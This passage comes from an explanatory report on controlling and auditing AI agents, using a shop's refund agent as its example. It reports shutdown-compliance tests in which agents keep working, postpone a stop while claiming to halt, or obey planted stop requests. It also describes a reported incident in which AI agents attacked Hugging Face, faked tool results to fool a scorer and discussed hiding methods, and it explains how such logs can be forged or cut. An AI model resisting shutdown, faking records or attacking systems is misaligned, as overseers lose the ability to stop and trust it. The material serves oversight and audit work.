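Whether a model obeys a request to stop matters even when a working gate would block refunds if the model ignored every instruction. The gate only controls effects. It can't be used to find out which customers the agent has promised an answer by Friday, or why the agent set one claim aside. An agent that obeys can leave its work in order, which makes a stop less disruptive and a restart quicker.

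Whether a model obeys a request to stop depends on its output, so testers can only measure how often it obeys. An enforced stop has to work even when the model doesn't obey.

### What a cooperating agent can add

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that automatically generates safety tests for agents, lists what an agent may do after a stop signal. The agent may inspect its pending work, cancel queued operations, save a checkpoint, write a status summary and ask for confirmation before resuming. It may not carry out queued operations, publish results or resume while the stop is in force. The refund agent could cancel its queued refunds, list its open cases and tell the agent that examines photographs to stop as well.

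The shop shouldn't depend on the agent for any of this, because the coordinated shutdown works from the shop's own records. But the agent's list is a useful second source, since it may include a task missing from those records.

The agent might also finish or reverse a refund that the shop's cleanup code doesn't recognise. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for reverting an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment it runs in, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both.

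Sometimes the shop wants the agent to drop one task and carry on with the rest, for example when a customer writes that the kettle works after all. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or retracted a request midway. Even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions.

### How ShutdownMod works

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the most thorough test of obedience so far. It turns recordings of agents at work into shutdown tests by cutting a recording off at some point, inserting a request to stop and giving the result to the model under test as if it were the model's own history. The model can then stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or ask for the request's signature to be checked. It can also ignore the request and propose its next command, which the test software records but doesn't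 run.

The recordings come from three collections of programming work. SWE-bench Verified contains bugs to fix in real software projects, Terminal-Bench 2 contains command-line tasks, and SWE-chat contains conversations between developers and coding agents. The experiment uses 50 recordings from each collection and interrupts each recording at ten points, with six different requests at each point. With seven models, this makes 63,000 planned tests.

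The six requests give different grounds for stopping:

- a plain instruction to stop now
- an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer
- a production failure that needs the computing resources
- a shutdown signal from a scheduler
- cancellation of the task by the team that asked for it
- a warning that the agent has used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it may process

An agent has good reason to doubt a message asking it to stop, because anyone who can add text to its input can write one. The researchers therefore sign each request with a secret key. The agent's instructions contain a fingerprint, a short code that identifies the operator's key, and the agent can ask a controller outside its workspace to check the signature. The signature covers the whole request, the task's identifier and the time of issue, so nobody can copy it onto a request for another task. Checking is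 optional, and an agent that stops without checking still passes.

### How often the models stopped

The table shows the percentage of replies in which each model chose to stop, with and without the signature check. All SWE-chat tests included the check. The last column comes from a separate test with planted requests.

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, without | SWE-chat, with check | Planted requests obeyed |
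|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 96.3 | 98.0 | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 92.7 | 98.6 | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2 | 93.3 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 26 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 97.1 | 96.3 | 93.9 | 77.0 | 99.9 | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 96.3 | 89.0 | 94.1 | 70.9 | 93.1 | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 97.4 | 91.3 | 73.9 | 52.5 | 89.9 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.6 | 84.0 | 71.5 | 93.3 | 97.4 | 5 of 32 |

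Most models stopped more often when they could check the signature. Biyani and colleagues report a larger improvement than the increase in stops, but their main measure treats the two conditions differently. It counts every reply with no decision as non-compliance when the agent has no way to check, but when the agent can check, it counts such a reply only if the agent also tried to keep working. By that measure, Fable 5's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench fell from 23% to zero with the check, although it still failed to choose a stop in 6% of replies. Deployers who want to know whether an agent stopped should therefore use the share of replies in which it chose to stop.

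DeepSeek's model showed the opposite effect on Terminal-Bench. With the check available, a fifth of its replies contained neither a decision nor any work, so the longer instructions may have confused it. The comparison is also rough, because the runs without a check used one interruption point per task and request instead of ten.

The rates also depend heavily on the request and its timing. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's non-compliance was 27% for the production failure but 2% for a cancelled task. Its rate fell from 22% when the request came near the start of a recording to 3% when it came near the end, while DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench rose from 2% to 6%. The developer predicts little about the rate. In a smaller test without signatures, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to stop in 44% of 50 runs, while the company's Opus 5 and Fable 5 stopped every time.

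### Telling a genuine request from a planted one

For the test in the last column, the researchers planted the overseer's emergency halt in files and database results that the agent read, and gave it no way to check signatures. The correct response in this test is to keep working. Gemini, which nearly always obeyed genuine requests, also obeyed 26 of the 32 planted ones, while Qwen obeyed none but often ignored genuine requests too.

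If a refund agent obeys planted requests to stop, a customer can halt it by pasting one sentence into a complaint. A few hundred such complaints would close the refund desk, so obeying is not necessarily the safer mistake, even though a stopped agent pays nobody.

Signatures should help, but ShutdownMod doesn't show that they solve the problem, because all the signed requests were genuine. GPT-5.6 Sol successfully checked the signature in only 7% of its Terminal-Bench replies but stopped almost every time, so it might well have obeyed a forged request too.

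The shop would do better to have the harness check every signature and pass on only valid requests. The shop can then tell the model to ignore any stop request that appears in a customer's message. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong similarly wanted people to be able to interrupt an agent only in ways its designers had specified, such as by sending a digitally signed message.

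### Why agents carried on

A separate model sorted the non-compliant replies from the runs with signatures by the reason the agent gave. On Terminal-Bench, the agent called the request suspicious in 39% of these replies and put the task first in another 22%. Most of the replies calling the request suspicious came from Qwen, which seldom used the available check in these cases. On SWE-bench, the agent gave no reason in 52% of replies and argued that the work was nearly finished in 14%. Kimi treated one budget warning, which was an order to stop, as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

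These are only the stated reasons, and some failures may not be resistance. In 18% of the SWE-chat cases, the agent said it would stop but chose the command for postponing the stop. Clearer instructions might fix those failures.

Verifying the stop request didn't guarantee compliance either. On SWE-chat, the non-compliance rate was about 1.1% when the controller had confirmed the signature and 2.0% otherwise. Confirmed requests still accounted for 61% of the non-compliant replies, because agents verified the request in 74% of all replies. Agents chose whether to check, so the difference in rates doesn't prove that checking made them more likely to comply.

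Most agents that failed on the two benchmarks kept issuing commands without announcing a refusal, so a monitor that checked only for refusals or postponements would have missed them. When the shop tests its refund agent, it should check what the agent tries to do next as well as what it writes.

### Whether the models recognised the test

Models may behave better if they can tell that they are being tested. Biyani and colleagues had two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, estimate the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation. The average was 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Transcripts of real use from another collection averaged 0.81, so the two models judged the SWE-chat tests to be about as realistic as real use. These scores don't show what the tested models recognised, but they do suggest that the shop should build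 its tests from its own recorded refund conversations rather than invented ones.

ShutdownMod also covers only programming work and checks only the agent's immediate response, so it would miss an agent that stops and later resumes without permission. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* counts that as a failure. Earlier tests found some models acting against a shutdown, and an agent that kept its operator from ever sending the request to stop would get a perfect score on ShutdownMod.

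### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to explain why a machine that pursues a goal might let someone switch it off. The machine's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person block it.

Suppose a machine can take an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If the machine acts at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits and leaves the person able to switch it off, a person who judges well will allow the good action and block the bad one, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Waiting is worth 6 more than acting at once because the person's decision depends on whether the action is good,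 which the machine can't determine by itself.

That gain depends on the person's judgment. If the person decides correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 7q − 6(1 − q), or 13q − 6. Waiting beats acting at once only if q is above 7/13, about 54%. If the person decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 0.5, so the machine does better by bypassing the switch.

The required accuracy rises as the machine becomes more confident that the action is good:

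| Probability that the action is good | Value if taken at once | Value with a perfect veto | Accuracy the person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 54% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 98% |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 100% |

A machine that is certain of an action's value gains nothing from letting a person veto it, even if that person never errs. Any chance of human error gives the machine a reason to avoid the switch. This is worrying for a shop whose staff approve refunds in a hurry and may make mistakes. The calculation assumes that people err equally often whatever is at stake, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly on unimportant choices. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and errors.

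Making a machine more unsure of what people want than the evidence warrants worsens its performance, because a machine with no idea what people want can't choose a useful action to propose. Doubt also may not be enough to make a machine obey a request to stop. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI agent might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn what people prefer.

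*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises an objection that matters more for deployers, which is that programming errors in a machine's reward function can remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. The machines that most need stopping may therefore lack that incentive. Carey would prefer a guarantee that rests on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small verified module. The external gate is close to this, since it works regardless of the model's incentives.

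The game describes an ideal decision-maker, but a language model that handles refunds may not weigh expected values at all. The game explains what could make a machine accept a stop, but it can't be used to predict how often a particular agent will.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong study agents that learn from rewards while they work. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it earns nothing. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although the shutdowns weren't meant to discourage it from going out. Another agent might learn to disable the button that shuts it down.

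A learning method is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, the agent's behaviour approaches what would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Q-learning, a standard method, has this property under certain conditions because it evaluates each step by the best action available next. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so actions forced by interruptions bias what it learns. A small change to Sarsa removes this bias.

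This result goes beyond the off-switch game, which concerns a single decision, but it doesn't provide a deterministic stop. The proofs allow the agent to ignore some presses of the button so that it can keep exploring while it learns. In one valid schedule, the chance of ignoring a press after t steps is c/log t, where the designer chooses c between 0 and 1 but can't set it to zero. With c at 0.1, the agent would still ignore about 0.7% of presses after a million steps. The agent doesn't need to ignore any presses if it finishes learning before deployment.

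Safe interruptibility also doesn't make an agent prepare its work so that an interruption does little harm. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how to build an agent that does this when given notice.

### Using a compliance rate

Even a very high stopping rate can't replace the gate. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped in 99.7% of the Terminal-Bench tests with a signature check. If the shop ran 40 copies of an agent with that rate and they failed independently, the chance that at least one kept paying refunds would be 1 − 0.997⁴⁰, or about 11%.

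The rate also comes from tests of agents doing ordinary work, but an owner orders a stop when something has gone wrong. An agent following instructions hidden in a customer's message may obey much less often than it did in the test. Biyani and colleagues tested only goals that agents received as part of their tasks, and they warn that agents with misaligned goals acquired in training may resist more.

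The shop can use the rate to plan an orderly stop. Suppose the refund agent hands over its work properly in 95% of tests based on the shop's own conversations. If 40 conversations are open at the time of the stop, staff should expect to reconstruct about two of them from the ledger and the database. A rate of 60% would mean reconstructing about 16, which might be a reason to choose another model or have more people on call.

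The gate should close before the harness asks the agent to stop and report. The agent then has no access to payments and can only describe its open cases and suggest what to cancel. If it refuses, the shop loses only the report. If the shop asked first and waited for an answer, the model's reply alone could use up the five seconds.

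## Keeping and testing a record that outsiders can rely on

After a stop, staff can use the ledger and the database to find out which refunds the agent left unfinished. An auditor who arrives six months later has a harder job, because she didn't see what happened, the shop may have switched to another model since, and the people who could explain the log may be the ones she is investigating. She therefore has to be able to understand the record without their help.

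### What an entry should contain

For any refund, the auditor will ask which agent acted, what it did and when, on whose authority, with which model version, instructions and data, and who approved it. Each question needs at least one field in the log. The refund for the broken kettle might produce this entry:

| Question | Content of the entry |
|---|---|
| Which agent? | Refund agent, copy 7, conversation 58213 |
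| What did it do? | Refund of 40 euros for order 90417, item 2 |
| When? | Requested 14:02:10, released by the gate 14:02:11, accepted by the payment company 14:02:13 |
| On whose authority? | Refund rule 12, limit 50 euros, set by J. Keller on 3 March |
| Which model and software? | Exact version of the model and of the harness |
| Which instructions? | Reference to the stored text of the instructions and refund rules |
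| Which data? | References to the customer's message and to the order record as the agent read it |
| Who approved it? | Nobody, because the amount was below the limit in rule 12 |
| What was the result? | Accepted, with the payment company's reference number |

An entry should record the model's version as well as its name, because a provider can put a new version behind the same name. It should also record the software version running on the machine that handled the refund, since machines can differ. At Knight Capital, one of eight servers ran different software from the rest. The shop has to keep a copy of the order record as the agent read it, because that record may change after the refund. When a person approves a refund, the entry should include what that person saw on the screen.

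The authority field needs to record the whole chain of delegation back to a person. A manager may delegate a task to one agent, which passes part of it to another, but Tallam notes that existing authorisation software typically keeps only the most recent caller. If the agent that examines photographs requested a refund, the auditor couldn't tell from its name alone whose authority it was using.

The conversation number and the order number let the auditor connect related entries. Tallam points out that a sequence of actions can be harmful even if each one is permitted. Ten refunds of 45 euros to the same card would each pass a 50-euro limit, and nobody looking at a single entry would see anything wrong.

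The gate should write the log, since it is ordinary code and every refund passes through it. It should write one entry before it releases a refund and another when the payment company replies. If the system crashes in between, staff can look up the refund that has no second entry.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

A hash chain is one way to make a log tamper-evident. It relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns any data into a short string, here called a fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, changing a single digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint.

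In a hash chain, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If H is the hash function, the fingerprint of entry n is

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

The fingerprints in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund of 40 euros | 0000 | 8c1e |
| 2 | Refund of 25 euros | 8c1e | 41fa |
| 3 | Refund of 30 euros | 41fa | d907 |

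Suppose an employee wants to hide part of a payment to a friend and changes entry 2 from 25 euros to 15:

1. The altered entry now has a different fingerprint, say 6b23.
2. Entry 3 still contains 41fa, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch.
3. The employee can put 6b23 into entry 3, but this changes the fingerprint of entry 3, so entry 4 no longer matches.
4. The employee therefore has to recompute every later fingerprint up to the end of the log.

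For that last step, a computer can recompute a million fingerprints within seconds, producing a consistent chain with a different final fingerprint. The chain therefore protects the log only if someone else already holds a fingerprint from before the change. If the shop sends its latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every hour, the employee can't rewrite anything older than an hour without producing a mismatch. Entries since the last transfer remain exposed, which at 2,000 refunds a day means about 83 refunds. Sending the fingerprint every minute would reduce that to one or two.

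### Proving that an entry belongs to the log

To check one old entry in a hash chain, an auditor must recompute every link from that entry to a fingerprint the auditor trusts. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. To build one, the shop pairs up the fingerprints of all entries and computes a new fingerprint from each pair. It then pairs up the new fingerprints and repeats this until only one fingerprint, the root, remains.

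A million entries need 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. To prove that the kettle refund is in the log, the shop gives the auditor the entry and 20 fingerprints, the neighbouring one from each round. The auditor combines the entry's fingerprint with the first neighbour, the result with the second, and so on, then compares the final result with the root she already holds. With a common hash function, the 20 fingerprints take 640 bytes. A log ten times as long needs four more fingerprints.

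If the refund agent writes ten entries per refund, counting lookups and emails, its log will reach a million entries in 50 days. If a customer disputes a refund, the shop can prove that her entry was in the log without showing her anyone else's. With a similar short proof, the shop can show that today's log begins with all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

Tallam reports that in a reference implementation, tamper evidence worked as designed and every recorded decision could be reconstructed. Tallam wrote the implementation, but the result is easy to believe because the mathematics is well understood. Real logs are more likely to fail because of what was put into them than because of a flaw in the tamper evidence.

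### What a tamper-evident log misses

A hash chain or Merkle tree covers only recorded entries. If a manager issues a refund on the payment company's website, the agent's log may omit it, and every hash will still match.

Cutting off the end of a log is also hard to detect. If the employee deletes the last hundred entries, the rest still form a valid chain. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the remaining numbers have no gap. The auditor can detect the cut only if she holds a fingerprint or root that covers any of the deleted entries.

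An entry may also be false when it is written. If a faulty tool reports a successful payment that never happened, the chain will preserve that report just as it would a true one.

To reduce these risks, the shop should keep the log on a separate system that the agent can't access. The gate's account should be able to add entries but not change or delete them, and the engineers who run the agent shouldn't administer the log. The shop should then reconcile the log by comparing it entry by entry with the records of the systems that received the agent's actions.

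| Where the refund appears | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Log and ledger, same amount | The refund went through as recorded |
| Log only | The payment failed or is still pending, or the entry is false |
| Ledger only | Staff issued the refund by hand, the agent went around the gate, or someone removed the entry |
| Both, different amounts | The payment company charged a fee or converted the currency, or someone altered the entry |

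The shop should match individual refunds, because totals can agree by accident. If the log lacks a real refund of 40 euros and contains an invented one for the same amount, the count and the sum will still be correct. Matching is simple if the payment company stores the same key that the gate uses to recognise duplicates. Refunds close to midnight may fall on different days in the two records, so a few differences will disappear the next morning.

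The payment company's ledger covers only payments. The shop needs the mail service's records to check emails, and the database's own history to check edits to customer data. Reading data is the hardest action to check because it changes nothing. If the agent copied every customer's address, only a log of database reads would show it, and many companies don't keep one.

### The Hugging Face breach

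The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that outsiders can reconstruct a lot from records that nobody designed for an audit. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
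| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its own research systems |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its agents' role |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a timeline that the company rebuilt from more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had a good account of what happened, and knew that the attackers were AI agents and which credentials they had touched. It did not know which model they used, which is the first thing an auditor would ask.

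Neither company had been able to identify the attackers from its own records, but they could once they compared identifiers that appeared in both. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account at the outside service. The shop gets the same benefit from shared identifiers by storing the payment company's reference number in every entry.

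Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It took them from the agents' logs on a rented computer and correlated them with its own platform's logs.

### What outside investigators could reconstruct

OpenAI also let three outside researchers spend six days at the company. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

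The researchers worked from a copy of the message board and from transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning and actions. To test whether their transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had posted each one. Using their early set of about 285 transcripts, they could find the source of only three of the 15 sampled messages about the attack, though OpenAI later found six. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

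OpenAI had assembled most of that set by searching for known signs of the intrusion, which may explain why so much was missing. For the final visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for any contact with the message board. The researchers then traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and six more only to an agent. With a sample of 100, the true share of messages traceable to an exact action could be from about 86% to 97%.

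The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated the missing times from moments when an agent saw a clock. They checked the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. Half of the estimates were within 12 seconds and 99.8% within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test also over-represented stretches with many known times. A timestamp on every action would have made the estimates unnecessary.

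Other gaps remained:

- The agents' machines sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased an estimated 3–4% of the agents' activity after they had found the board, and some transcripts ended early.
- Agents also exchanged information through other channels, which the copy of the board didn't include.
- Many agents stopped at the same time around the start of 12 July, and the researchers don't know why.
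- At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool results that the agents had faked.
- The agents had obtained administrator rights over the system holding the message board by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied it.

The faked results show why tamper evidence isn't enough. In one transcript, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed the word REAL, but the recorded output was SPOOFTEST. A hash chain would have preserved the faked line unchanged. Wijk and colleagues found only small and obvious tests of this kind, though they note that subtler ones would be harder to see. A record from the machine that ran the command would have exposed the difference, provided the agents couldn't access it.

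A fingerprint could have helped with the last gap. The researchers saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and they think significant changes are unlikely. Someone outside the system who held a root from 18 July could have checked whether the agents had altered any earlier messages.

OpenAI acknowledges that many agents also shared one credential for the internal service that hosted the board, so a request made with that credential could have come from any of them. The shop should give every copy of its refund agent its own credential. Otherwise, it can't fill in the "which agent" field reliably.

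The researchers had unusually good access, but OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their account. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of the attack, so the researchers couldn't run it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says such an investigation needs, among other things, complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved.

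### Reconstruction and replay

An auditor reconstructs a refund by using records to establish what happened. In a replay, she gives the model the same input again and checks whether it makes the same request. A system can be auditable even if a replay produces a different result, though people often assume otherwise. The ledger shows that the customer received 40 euros even if the model would refuse the refund today. Getting the same request in a replay also doesn't prove that the model made it in March.

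Exact replay is also surprisingly hard. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and normally picks one at random according to these probabilities. At temperature zero, a setting that makes the model always pick the most probable token, identical prompts should give identical answers.

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City",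 and more differences followed.

The cause starts with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the sum. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. When two tokens are almost equally probable, such a tiny difference can determine which one the model chooses, and every later token depends on that choice.

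The order of the additions changes because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its additions differently depending on the size of the batch. So the answer to a complaint about a kettle can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. A common theory instead blames the many processors that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that the same multiplication on the same data gave identical results every time.

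The researchers rewrote the three kinds of operation in which the order of addition matters, so that this order stays the same whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on this work to make outputs repeatable in SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

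Repeatability still applies only to a fixed set-up. Thinking Machines Lab warns that different hardware or software versions may give different results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also found significant differences in responses when the number or version of the graphics processors changed, especially in models that reason at length before they answer. The shop probably rents its model and so can't control the hardware or software, and the provider may retire the model within a few years.

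The log must therefore contain the model's actual replies, because nobody can count on regenerating them. The auditor can then replay everything except the model. She feeds the recorded request for 40 euros into the same version of the harness, with the same rules and order data, and checks that it makes the same decision. The harness is ordinary code, so a different result means the record is incomplete or someone has changed something.

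### Why stated reasoning is not proof

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the shop should keep this text if its provider supplies it, because it can reveal an intention that the actions alone don't show. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, agents openly discussed faking their records. In every case the researchers saw, the agents' stated aim was to trick an automated scorer rather than a person. The faked results would have looked the same with either aim.

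But the reasoning is also text generated by the model and, as Pan and colleagues warn, may not match the process behind the action. It may not match the action either. In Biyani and colleagues' shutdown tests, some agents said they would stop and then chose to postpone, so an auditor who read only the explanation would have been wrong about what the agent did.

A stated reason can also be mistaken or unclear. The agents faked tool results because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts, but OpenAI's version of the test apparently included no such check. One agent wrote that it should hold back a method to avoid a "service patch", and the researchers couldn't tell whether it was trying to hide from people.

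What reviewers find in a record also depends on their standards. A search of the transcripts found clear interest in tampering among at least 20% of the agents, but earlier searches with looser criteria found it in about 50%. Most of the reviewers were AI agents, and Wijk and colleagues found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing.

Replay can provide better evidence about causes, even when it isn't exact. Suppose the refund agent wrote that it paid because a photograph showed a cracked kettle. The auditor can run the request 200 times with the photograph and 200 times without it. If the agent pays in 190 runs with the photograph and 185 without, the photograph made little difference. Because the experiment tests the model's general tendency and not the particular run in March, it can support an explanation but not prove it.

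### Testing the record

The shop can test its record before an auditor relies on it. Tests that alter entries should use a copy of the log, but the copy must go through the same routine checks and alarms as the original.

| Test | What the tester does | The record fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild | Picks refunds at random from the payment company's ledger and gives an outsider only the log | The outsider can't answer one of the auditor's questions, or an answer contradicts the ledger |
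| Alter | Changes an old amount | The check raises no alarm |
| Delete | Removes an entry from the middle | The check raises no alarm |
| Cut | Removes the last hundred entries after their fingerprint has gone to the auditor | Nobody notices that the log is too short |
| Rewrite | Changes an entry and recomputes all later fingerprints | Nobody notices that the log no longer matches the auditor's fingerprint |
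| Reach | Tries to edit the log with the agent's own credentials | The edit succeeds |
| Silence | Switches off the log and requests a refund on the test system | The refund goes through without an entry |
| Compare | Matches a month of log entries with the ledger, one by one | Any difference remains unexplained |

An unaltered copy should pass all the checks, because a check that always raises an alarm can't show whether a record was altered. The tester should also measure how long a person takes to respond to an alarm. If the shop compares fingerprints once a year, an employee may have eleven months to explain away a missing entry.

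In the rebuild test, a tester who starts from the log and looks for each refund in the ledger will find false entries but cannot find refunds that the log omits. To find those, she has to start from the ledger, as Wijk and colleagues started from the message board and searched for the authors. She should also draw the sample herself, because the shop may choose well-documented refunds without meaning to deceive anyone.

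The outsider should score each question separately because, as with Joshi's checklist, an average could hide a field that is always missing.

By the 3/n rule, even if all 300 sampled refunds can be reconstructed, about 1% of refunds could still lack a usable record. That margin is acceptable for accidental gaps, but sampling is poor protection against fraud. If an employee hides 20 of the month's 60,000 refunds, a random sample of 300 has about a 10% chance of including at least one. A computer can match all 60,000 against the ledger and will find all 20. The shop should therefore match every refund automatically and sample only for questions that need a human reader.

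To pass the silence test, the gate must refuse refunds whenever it can't write to the log, so a full disk could stop refunds. This trade-off seems right for payments, because the shop can issue a delayed refund the next day. A system that people need at all times might instead write to a second log.

### Privacy and cost

A complete record of refund conversations contains names, addresses and sometimes sensitive details, such as a customer's remark that she needs the money for medicine. Keeping all of it would help an auditor but conflict with data protection law. A hash chain makes the conflict worse, because erasing a customer's message from an entry breaks the chain just as a fraudulent edit would.

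The usual solution is to keep personal text out of the chain. The shop stores the message in a separate database and puts only its fingerprint into the log, so it can later delete the message without breaking the chain. The shop should add a random number to the message before computing the fingerprint and delete the number along with the message. Otherwise, anyone with a list of customers' email addresses could compute the fingerprint of each and see which one matches. Regulators may still regard the remaining fingerprint as personal data, so the shop should get legal advice before relying on this method.

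Once the shop deletes a conversation, an auditor can still confirm that the agent refunded 40 euros under rule 12, but can no longer check whether the complaint justified the refund. It therefore makes sense to keep different parts of the record for different periods. The shop might keep conversations for as long as customers can dispute a refund, and entries about money for as long as its accounting rules require. If the agent falls under the EU's high-risk rules, the shop would also have to keep the logs for at least six months.

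Logs should not contain passwords or access tokens, because anyone who could read the log could use them, which would make it a target. Hugging Face's records of the attack referred to stolen credentials, which was one reason the company was glad it had analysed the records on its own computers. It had first tried commercial AI services, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. Companies that expect to analyse large logs with AI should check in advance whether their chosen model will accept them.

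Businesses also have information they want to keep confidential. Wijk and colleagues included more than a hundred excerpts of the agents' reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim in the published one. A Merkle tree can prove that an excerpt is genuine while the rest stays confidential, but someone independent still has to see the whole record to judge whether the excerpt is typical.

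Storage is cheap for a system of this size. If each refund takes five exchanges with the model and each exchange takes up 40 kilobytes, the shop produces 400 megabytes a day, or about 146 gigabytes a year. If half the customers also sent a three-megabyte photograph, that would add about a terabyte a year. Cloud storage typically costs two cents per gigabyte a month, so keeping a full year's records would cost about 25 dollars a month.

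Reading the records can cost far more. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 for each of their 1,300 transcripts. Those transcripts were extremely long, and a refund conversation would cost much less to analyse. Still, an auditor can search separate fields for the amount, the rule and the approver in seconds, while finding the same facts in a conversation requires a person or another model to read it.

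## Assigning responsibility before deployment

An auditor can tell from the log entry for the kettle refund that J. Keller, the shop's head of customer payments, set the 50-euro limit. It is harder to say whether Keller should be held responsible for the refund if the customer's photograph was forged. He didn't decide to pay that customer, and he couldn't have predicted that the model would. On one well-known view, holding him or anyone else responsible would be unfair.

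### When nobody could have predicted the action

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The operator learns from the manual what the machine will do, and accepts responsibility for the consequences by switching it on. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

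This practice assumes that the responsible person knew the relevant facts and had control, meaning she could choose between actions. Matthias thinks machines that learn undermine both conditions. One of his examples is a lift system that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer programmed the learning method correctly, but the system has since changed its own settings, so the manufacturer couldn't have predicted or prevented the delay.

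His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could know about and control.
2. Nobody has enough knowledge or control of the particular actions of a learning machine.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible for those actions.
4. Society won't give up such machines, so there will be more and more harm for which nobody is responsible.

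The refund agent is a slightly different case, because its model probably doesn't learn while it works. But Matthias has a similar worry about neural networks after training, since engineers can't tell what such a network has learned by inspecting it and can only test it. Keller has the same problem with the language model.

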